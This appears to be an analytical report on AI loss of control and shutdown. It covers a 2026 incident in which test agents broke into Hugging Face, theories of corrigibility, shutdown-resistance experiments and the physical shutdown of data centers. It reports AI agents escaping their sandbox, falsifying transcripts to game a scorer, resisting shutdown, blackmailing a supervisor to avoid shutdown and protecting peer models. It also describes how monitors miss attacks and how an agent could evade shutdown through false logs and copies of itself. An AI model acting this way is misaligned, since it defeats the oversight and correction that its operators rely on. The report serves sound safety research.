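
OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time. In May its staff noticed a problem but did not act, in June they decided not to stop, and in July the company took days to notice the attack. A better off switch would have changed little, because nearly all the delay came before anyone tried to use one.

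Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. It was not one in the 2026 Safety Report's sense, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It fits RAND's definition if one thinks the results could have been catastrophic. Under the EU's definition, the answer depends on whether a company can "reliably" shut down a model when the company does not know it needs to. On Apollo's scale, the incident was a deviation, because the damage fell far short of a national emergency.

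The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the agents' transcripts. The entries they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But people would rely on the same records to find out what happened, so false entries could make future incidents harder to notice.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

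OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions. When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

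OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the new rule would have left enough time even for a response as slow as the one on July 19.

The most important change is to what staff do when they are unsure. In June, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a good reason to let a test continue. The rule could be hard to sustain if there are many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in a thousand, a test with 20,000 runs would produce 20 false alarms, and staff who kept pausing important experiments for nothing might start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

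The 30-minute notification period also starts only when a monitor detects the activity, which may be long after it began. And an hour is too slow for some harms, such as a flash crash or a faulty update to every hospital computer in a country.

### A warning shot or an ordinary security failure?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, regards the incident as a warning that people could lose control of AI altogether. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." The argument runs as follows:

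1. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days on ambitious projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.
2. After another jump of this size, agents might try hard to maintain a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs inside an AI company without human knowledge or permission. Cotra expects the best agents to be capable of this within about six months, or by the end of February 2027.
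3. The hidden agents could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring that might expose them.
4. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gain control of the company and of the models it builds.
5. By then governments and armed forces might depend on those models, which would let the agents seize power.

Cotra also worries that the next group of agents will hide better. She said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

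Many security experts see the Hugging Face incident as a familiar security problem. Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI put models trained to exploit software flaws into an environment that was never designed to hold hostile programs. The agents could all write to the same service, which let them leave each other messages, and that service was connected to the internet. Engineers have known for decades that they should assume the barriers around hostile programs will fail and add others behind them.

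In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) describes AI companies as "ordinary firms that cut corners." Klonick warns that talk of unstoppable machines makes OpenAI's product look impressive and steers lawmakers toward kill switches. She would rather have mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to others. The timeline supports part of this argument, since OpenAI already had the means to stop its agents and was slow to use them.

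Commentators also dispute the word "rogue." In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compares the models to a dog whose owner sends it to fetch a ball but has left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after an experiment got out of hand, and asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the same computer crime law. A reader replies that prosecutors proved intent in the Morris case and would find that harder here.

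Klonick and Buckley commented before the August reports revealed how many agents took part and how they cooperated. Unlike the dog in Buckley's analogy, which does not know that the park is off limits, many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the agents on the message board at the time joined in anyway. Bad security explains how they got out, but not why they behaved this way once they could. OpenAI attributes the behavior to training that had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for communicating through improvised channels.

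Cotra's argument is strongest on how much the behavior changed in six months and weakest on what would follow. The "more than 50%" figure is an impression, because nobody has a scale for progress toward a takeover. The later steps also require people to keep missing the signs, but the agents in July were easy to notice. They crashed a server and left a record of about 17,600 actions at Hugging Face. Cotra replies that they were hardly trying to hide from people and could easily have done so. They were also not a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started them and knew they were running.

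Better safeguards also make a large difference, at least for now. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its public products, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that companies can prevent much of the behavior with ordinary safeguards. But the agents those safeguards restrain will become more capable, and a small remaining tendency matters more when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

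### Other incidents in 2026

Later reports showed that the July attack was one of several. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists agent attacks on a German wiki, a gym's booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, none of which did significant damage. 80,000 Hours warns that future attacks could, because developers have already trained far more capable systems and nobody knows what would happen if a similar group of agents attacked a bank or a hospital.

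Even a small harm can become irreversible while nobody is watching. Suppose an agent sends the police a false tip about a murder, and its developer finds out two months later. By then officers may have questioned an innocent person, and withdrawing the tip would not undo that.

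## Whether an AI system will accept being shut down

A company that runs an agent on its own servers can end the session without the agent's cooperation. Cooperation matters when the agent could interfere, for example because its credentials give it access to the program that carries out the shutdown, it can influence the people who decide whether to shut it down, or it has copies on other machines. It also matters when the quickest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out what reasons an agent might have to accept or avoid shutdown, and experimenters have interrupted real models to see what they do.

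### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument in one line, which Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine sent for coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In full, the argument runs:

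1. The system chooses actions that help it achieve its goal.
2. For almost any goal, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
3. A capable system will work this out.
4. It will therefore avoid shutdown when it can.
5. It will do so even when it is about to cause a catastrophe and people are trying to stop it.

People have objected to every step of this argument. One objection is that current AI models may not pursue goals in the sense the argument requires. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximizing anything. Still, developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent that keeps trying until a task is done behaves much like one with a goal.

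Continued running does not serve every goal. For example, an agent told to file a report and then stop gains nothing from running after it has filed the report. A system may also fail to notice that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal, though this becomes less likely as models improve.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, focuses on the last two steps of the argument. An agent can have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want, so staying on might help it fetch the coffee and still be the wrong choice overall. A catastrophe that ended civilization would also make most goals harder to achieve. The final step assumes that the agent gives little weight to human welfare, or that something else outweighs it, and Thorstad finds that supporters of the argument have not defended this assumption.

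This is a good objection to the claim about extinction. It is weaker for smaller harms, because an agent that deletes a hospital's records may not realize that it is doing damage. It could care about patients and still think the order to stop is a mistake.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), whose argument Thorstad also examines, give a mathematical reason to expect trained agents to avoid shutdown. Many different goals would earn an agent the same rewards in the situations it meets in training, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to end up with any of them. If one of these goals favors shutdown in some new situation, one can make another goal by swapping the value it puts on shutdown with the value it puts on a state the agent can keep returning to. The new goal favors staying on if the agent cares enough about the distant future. Each such state provides another goal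 that favors staying on, so goals that favor shutdown can become a small minority.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because it is unfamiliar, and language models also apply what they have learned to new cases. Experiments are needed to find out how well they do this for shutdown.

### Corrigibility

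Soares and colleagues (2015) introduced the term corrigible for an agent that cooperates with correction. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

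An agent that obeys every stop command can still be hard to shut down. It might talk its operator out of giving the command, or fail to mention that the stop button no longer works. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), also distinguish the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because an agent may have created other agents that keep running after it stops.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) lists three conditions for their stricter standard, shutdown instructability. The agent must always shut down when asked, it must make sure that people ask whenever continuing would do more harm than good, and shutting down must never be harmful. An agent that runs a hospital ventilator, for example, would meet the last condition only if somebody could take over immediately.

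### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a design that gives an agent its own reason not to disable its off switch. Their agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the agent off.

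Suppose an agent is considering a change to a company's database. The change is worth +3 to the company with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A manager who always judges correctly would allow the change only when it is good, so deferring to this manager yields 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, which is 1.6 more than acting at once. This difference is an option value, like the value of waiting before deployment, except that here the agent learns from the manager's decision.

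Real managers make mistakes. If this one errs with probability e, the company loses an average of 1.8e from good changes the manager stops and 1.6e from bad ones the manager allows. Deferring then yields 1.8 − 3.4e. This is better than acting if e is below about 0.47, so the manager only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

That tolerance disappears as the agent becomes more confident:

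| Probability that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a manager who never errs | Deferring is better if the manager errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 47% of the time |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 13% of the time |
| 0.99 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 1.3% of the time |

An agent that is 99% sure would do better to act without permission if the manager makes one mistake in 50 decisions.

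Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does strictly better if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. An agent with no doubts about its action will override anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes it should. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers can't just make an agent doubt everything, because an agent with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful.

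The result is fragile in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information could disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent can have a reason to disable the switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if the two have different information. This is usually the case when an agent has read 10,000 log entries and its manager has read a summary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's result that an agent with wrong initial beliefs about people's values or judgment can resist correction, even when its designers used this framework to prevent that.

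### Neth's objection

Neth argues that uncertainty about human preferences does not guarantee that an AI system will defer to humans. In one of his examples, an assistant is 90% sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer is reliable. Booking without asking is better if the answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading. People misspeak, lie and deceive themselves more often than that, and Neth points out that an agent with a realistic picture of people would know this.

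An agent may also place no value on the information. The proof assumes an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn, because evidence might mislead them. Following the rules exactly also takes so much computation that no real system could be sure of always doing it.

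An agent can reasonably overrule people who are probably wrong if its starting beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human values correctly, but they would now have to specify the agent's starting beliefs about those values correctly, which may be just as hard. Neth accepts that such an agent might defer to people nearly every time. The remaining cases still matter if the action is irreversible, and Neth sees no good reason to think they would be extremely rare.

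### Thornley's problem and proposed solution

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

Thorstad explains the central argument that an AI agent may interfere with its own shutdown. Suppose the agent can block the shutdown button, press it or leave it alone. It has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about what happens but not about whether it tampered with the button. It will block the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and press it if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes, and an agent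 with a job to do usually will have one.

Thorstad replies that an agent could prefer to keep working and also prefer to stop once someone asks. In Thorstad's example, a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. For an agent, the request is evidence that something is wrong, and the agent may also want to avoid disobeying. This argument assumes that the agent already cares what people want, so the disagreement is again about how well training instills that concern.

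Thornley's solution does not depend on such concern. The agent prefers one future to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It therefore tries to do well however long it runs, but gains nothing by preventing shutdown. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small games, where an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can step on a button that prolongs the game. They rewarded the agents for choosing short and long games equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in each. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

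The main difficulty is lost performance. In an invented example, an agent can collect one coin in a short game or ten in a long one. An ordinary agent always prolongs the game and gets ten. Thornley's agent prolongs it half the time and averages 5.5, and this shortfall grows with the value of the long game. Thorstad calls the loss a "safety tax" and doubts that the present evidence justifies it.

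Making an agent accept shutdown may reduce its usefulness only slightly in ordinary use, because people can decide how long it runs. An office that wants another week of work can leave the agent on. The loss would be greater if the job required the agent to keep itself running, for instance by renewing the rental of its own server.

### Giving a system the goal of being shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Goldstein and Robinson, discusses making shutdown an AI system's main goal, as does Conitzer. Because a system that switched itself off immediately would be useless, designers would put the off switch out of its reach and give it ordinary work as a second goal. A system too weak to reach the switch would do the work, while one strong enough to be dangerous would reach the switch and turn itself off. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, compares this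 design to a pressure valve.

In Conitzer's version, the system runs inside two barriers, with the shutdown switch between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability could get through it. For example, if designers fear that a system might gain unrestricted access to the internet, they can set up a web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits.

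The main difficulty is that designers have to foresee every dangerous ability and provide a matching route to the switch. Conitzer shows that they would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions hold:

1. For every dangerous system, a weaker one could already reach the switch.
2. The designers test a system of this weaker kind before they build the dangerous one.
3. It switches itself off at once.
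4. The designers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer regards these assumptions as strong. The last one is about people, who might instead move the switch further away and try again.

A system that wants people to shut it down might manipulate them into doing so, perhaps by frightening them. Soares and colleagues raised this problem, which Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious than it looks. Conitzer also warns that a useful system might run for years without managing to turn itself off, then find a way to do so after a country's hospitals had come to depend on it.

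### The 2025 experiments

Palisade Research published the best-known shutdown experiment in September 2025. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad. When the user instructed them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs under a clearer instruction to comply even if the task was unfinished, and in 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction." The researchers ran more than 100,000 trials in all. *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives the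 highest rate as 97%, under explicit instructions not to interfere.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported the results along with the suggestion that models might be developing a "survival drive." Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, offered the simpler explanation that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had not been told clearly which took priority. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle.

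They tested this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. When the instructions stated that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, all three models complied every time, including when the message added that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied under the original instructions when the order to shut down came after the math problems.

The two teams disagree less than the headlines suggested. Schlatter and colleagues also think the models avoided shutdown because of unfinished tasks, and do not claim that the models want to survive. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on a desire to survive either. He predicted that a machine would avoid shutdown to finish a task, even one as simple as fetching coffee.

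The follow-up tests show that clear instructions can take priority over the task, at least in the models tested. Operators who rely on such instructions would have to foresee each conflict and word the instruction well. Grok 4 resisted shutdown two-thirds of the time despite an instruction that most people would have found clear enough.

In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails. Claude Opus 4 learned from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Most of the models tested also used blackmail in a version that gave them no particular goal, so conflicting instructions cannot easily explain the behavior. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a wish to survive, poor reasoning about the company's interests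 or suspicion of the setup.

Migliarini and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate self-preservation by reversing roles. They asked a model whether a company should replace its current software with a newer version, telling the model in one case that it was the current version and in the other that it was the replacement. A model is biased toward itself if it invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement.

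Even a consistent bias in a model's shutdown responses does not establish a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes this point about its own results, which come from a test where a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP. A model that picks KEEP avoids shutdown in the test but may have no aim of preserving itself.

### Tests of 2026 models

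Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published the most extensive recent results in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They inserted a shutdown request into records of agents at work and recorded how a model responded. They tested seven models on two sets of programming tasks and on 50 recorded sessions between real developers and coding agents. They used six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

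An agent that receives an order to stop can't always know whether it comes from its operator or from an outsider who planted the text. Earlier tests had left this problem open, so Biyani and colleagues let the models check a digital signature that proved who had sent the request. With this check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

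The table gives results for the set of tasks with the most failures. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a false stop order in a file or search result, and the right response was to carry on.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a false order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
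| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no way to verify who gave a shutdown order, most of those that reliably obeyed genuine orders were also easy to stop with false ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false orders but also 23% of the genuine ones. When it could verify the source, it obeyed every genuine order on these tasks. Much apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be caution about who is giving the order, and operators can reduce it by giving agents a way to check.

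In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so caution does not explain every failure. Some models put the task first, and others continued so that they could submit nearly complete work. Told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Models were most likely to comply when the reason given was that the team had canceled the task, which left nothing to finish.

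In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the models' failures involved no refusal or request for delay. The model just carried on, so a company that watched only for open refusals would miss these failures.

In a University of California study, models also acted to keep other models running, which the researchers call "peer preservation" (Fortune, April 2026). The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the cause, this behavior is a reason for companies not to rely on one AI model to shut down another.

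### From the laboratory to deployed systems

A laboratory test can establish that a model sometimes ignores a shutdown request and show which instructions make that less likely. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on one set of programming tasks and 11.7% on the other, so a company whose agents answer customers or order supplies can't assume that either rate applies to its agents.

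Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each record came from a test. The programming tasks scored about 0.95 or higher. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for records of real use, so the results from those sessions are probably a better guide to deployment.

The tests also leave out the most dangerous case. Biyani and colleagues measured what a model does after it receives a shutdown request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing tasks the researchers had given them, and a model that had acquired a harmful goal of its own during training might resist much harder. Thorstad points out that the worst possible outcome in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues was some extra math.

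An agent with a good score can still be unsafe in other respects. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with at least 99.7% of requests in each setting when it could check the signature, yet it was one of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

Small failure rates also matter when there are many agents. If a company told 10,000 agents to stop and 0.3% ignored the order, 30 would continue. If they were running on the company's own servers, it could end their sessions directly in a few minutes. This would be harder if the agents had access to the shutdown controls or had moved to servers outside the company.

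### Stopping someone else's agent

The owner of a website has no control over an agent that a stranger sends to attack it. Lee, Kim and Park built the KILLBENCH benchmark in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* to test whether text on a web page can stop such an agent partway through a harmful task. They used 550 harmful requests, including ones for harassment, cybercrime and collecting personal data, and placed a stop message on the second page that each agent opened.

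They compared four kinds of message: one selected by an automated search, a handwritten command, a legal notice citing computer crime laws, and a string of characters optimized by an algorithm. They also tested whether each message disrupted agents doing legitimate work.

| Message | Harmful runs stopped at once | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 79% |
| Selected by automated search | 47% | 22% |
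| Handwritten command | 46% | 1% |
| Legal notice | 23% | 2% |
| Optimized string | 4% | 48% |

The first column is an average over several models and agent types, excluding runs in which the agent refused the task before it saw the message. The second column is for GPT-5.2 alone.

Results varied widely around these averages. The best message stopped 98% of runs with one version of Grok 4.3, while the four messages averaged 46% with GPT-5.2 and only 9% with Google's Gemma 4. When the agents had instructions to ignore such messages, the best message stopped 16% of runs. With a model stripped of its safety training, it still stopped 39%, but the legal notice stopped almost none.

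These rates are probably higher than a website could expect, because every agent that reached the second page saw the message. In practice, an agent might never open the page with the message. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and they measured whether the agent stopped but not whether it had already done harm.

The bigger problem is that none of the messages could reliably stop harmful agents while leaving legitimate ones running. The handwritten command stopped nearly half of the harmful runs, but also almost all of the useful work. Biyani and colleagues likewise found that anyone can easily disrupt a model that obeys any stop order it reads. A signature check solves this for an operator who wants the agent to obey, but a criminal has no reason to install one. Lee and colleagues suggest that websites limit the disruption by placing the message only where an agent could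 do serious damage, such as on payment and account pages.

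## Whether a system that has spread can be stopped physically

People can stop an agent that ignores orders by cutting off something it needs. Every copy needs chips and electricity to run, and a network connection to affect anything outside its own machine. But people have to know where the copies are to cut these off. The copies might all be in one known data center, at several known sites, or on machines that nobody has found.

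The essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which grew out of a meeting at Britain's foreign ministry, lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- it acts before people can react;
- people do not notice its power or the harm it does;
- it has no single point of failure;
- people depend on it;
- it can defend itself, for example with cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection;
- it copies itself or keeps growing.

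Any one of these can be enough. Some come from ordinary good engineering and business, since customers want a service that survives a power cut and companies want customers to rely on their products. The essay predicts that dependence will cause trouble first, partly because people may become emotionally attached to AI systems.

### One known data center

The operator of a data center can cut the power to any server there within minutes, because it controls the grid connection and the backup generators. If the operator cooperates, the main drawback is that other customers' work on the same machines also stops.

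Colgan and colleagues consider what would happen if the people in charge were unwilling or unable to act. They arrange the possible measures in six steps, the last of which is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Measure | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer, company using the agent | The system hides what it does, or nobody watches closely enough |
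| 2 | Disconnect the agent or cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the data center | Its operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
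| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Even the first step, detection, is unreliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were detected in all ten. For the second step, blocking access, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, but a company can block only the accounts it knows about.

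Authorities would need the last step only if the earlier ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues list four ways this could happen: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the AI system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. If each had an independent 10% chance, all four would happen together in one case in 10,000. But a capable system acting to avoid shutdown could cause several of them at once by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so the real chance could be much higher.

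### An agent in a rented data center

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with the mid-sized firm that licenses a model's closed weights. The firm adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a data center that rents space to many companies. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees.

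Step 1 fails because the agent feeds the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing. Step 2 fails because the agent has created new credentials through the firm's billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them. Step 3 fails because the developer's license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the firm's machines.

The firm could still switch off its rented servers once the victims convinced it that something was wrong. If the firm trusted its logs instead, the building's operator could cut off the firm's machines, but the operator would have to act against a paying customer on the word of outsiders. A court could order the operator to act, but that would take time. Officials could isolate the building from the internet only by reaching every company with a connection into it. Cutting the building's grid power would affect all the other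 tenants, and the backup generators would then start.

Colgan and colleagues therefore consider a grid cut "at best a weak backstop." An operator who wants to stop the agent doesn't need the utility's help, and if the operator can't or won't stop it, the generators will keep it running until they run out of fuel.

### Backup power and the law

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. After a power line failed outside Washington, data centers that had been drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*.

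Some data centers use on-site power as more than a backup. Dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of SpaceXAI's Colossus data center, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. To cut power to a site like this, somebody would have to shut off the gas as well as the grid connection. Authorities may not know what equipment a site has. New Jersey fined a data center $1 million after a drone revealed 62 secretly installed gas generators, Hale (2026) reports in *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine*.

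Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power at short notice, and that the government would realistically have to go to court if companies did not act voluntarily. They also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

Recent disputes over electricity shortages show how limited the existing authority over data centers' power is. In August, PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a procedure to make data centers use their generators when supplies run dangerously low. PJM said it had no authority to curtail their power, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centers more responsibility during shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block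 Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*).

Measures of this kind would not stop an AI system, because they move data centers onto generators and leave the computers running. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department also asked data centers to switch to generators during a heat wave in July. Good backup power helps households in a heat wave, but it also makes cutting grid power less effective against a dangerous AI system.

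Shutting down even one site could have serious consequences if the government depends on it. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department called a gas-powered xAI data center critical to national security and revealed that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war.

The conclusions of Colgan and colleagues apply to US law and to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They think officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if a system threatened civilization. They do not cover international coordination or controls built into the model. They also assume that the system cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. If it can do so faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, they think shutting down the hardware is unlikely to work.

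### Copies at several known sites

If all the copies run on a developer's hosted service, the developer can stop them together, even when the service uses many data centers. Stopping them is harder when they run in data centers operated by different companies, because a copy that survives in one may start new copies elsewhere.

Suppose copies are running at 20 sites, and the authorities have a 95% chance of shutting each one down in time. If the chances are independent, they have a 36% chance of stopping all 20. A surviving copy might then rebuild the population. If each copy tried to replicate once an hour, at the 6% success rate from Air and colleagues' laboratory tests, one copy would become about 66 in three days. Growth would probably be slower outside the laboratory, but the authorities could still face more copies in a second round of shutdowns than they missed in the first.

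Cutting the network connections before cutting the power would stop the copies from spreading or coordinating over the internet and give operators more time to shut down the machines. However, somebody would have to find every connection at every site, and each site's other customers would lose their service too.

If authorities disconnected many large data centers at once, they could also disturb the electrical grid, which has to keep supply and demand in balance. When data centers near Washington suddenly stopped drawing 3.1 gigawatts, lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago, according to ZURB. Grid operators would therefore need to plan the order of the cuts in advance.

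### Circuit breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher argues that the right way to stop AI systems depends on whether they are resisting. In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to escape. For example, many agents might react to one another too quickly for people to keep up, as trading programs did in the flash crash. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

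For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic safeguards that interrupt the activity and allow a quick restart. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves the safe range. Circuit breakers work because separating the parts of a dangerous interaction ends it. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

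A short interruption is less useful against an adversary, which could wait for the restart or change its methods. Here Gruetzemacher recommends measures that grow more severe with the threat. Officials would authorize each one deliberately and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He divides the measures for both kinds of incident into three classes:

| Class | Extent | Against an adversary | For an accident |
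|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic stops, limits on speed, human approval |
| 1 | Parts of the computing and network infrastructure | Shutdown of networks and computing sites | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of a national network |
| 2 | Widespread critical infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

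Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. Widespread power cuts could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Class 2 measures make sense only against a threat comparable to human disempowerment. He also expects few incidents to involve just two or three data centers, because a system that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many. Authorities may therefore have to move suddenly from a local response to a very large one.

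The main practical difficulty is telling the two kinds of incident apart. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this is important and that the framework does not explain how to do it. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, staff who saw only the break-in might reasonably have assumed a more hostile aim than cheating on a test. A cautious operator could trip the circuit breaker first and restart only after investigators had ruled out an adversary, although long interruptions would make false alarms more expensive.

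### Copies at unknown sites

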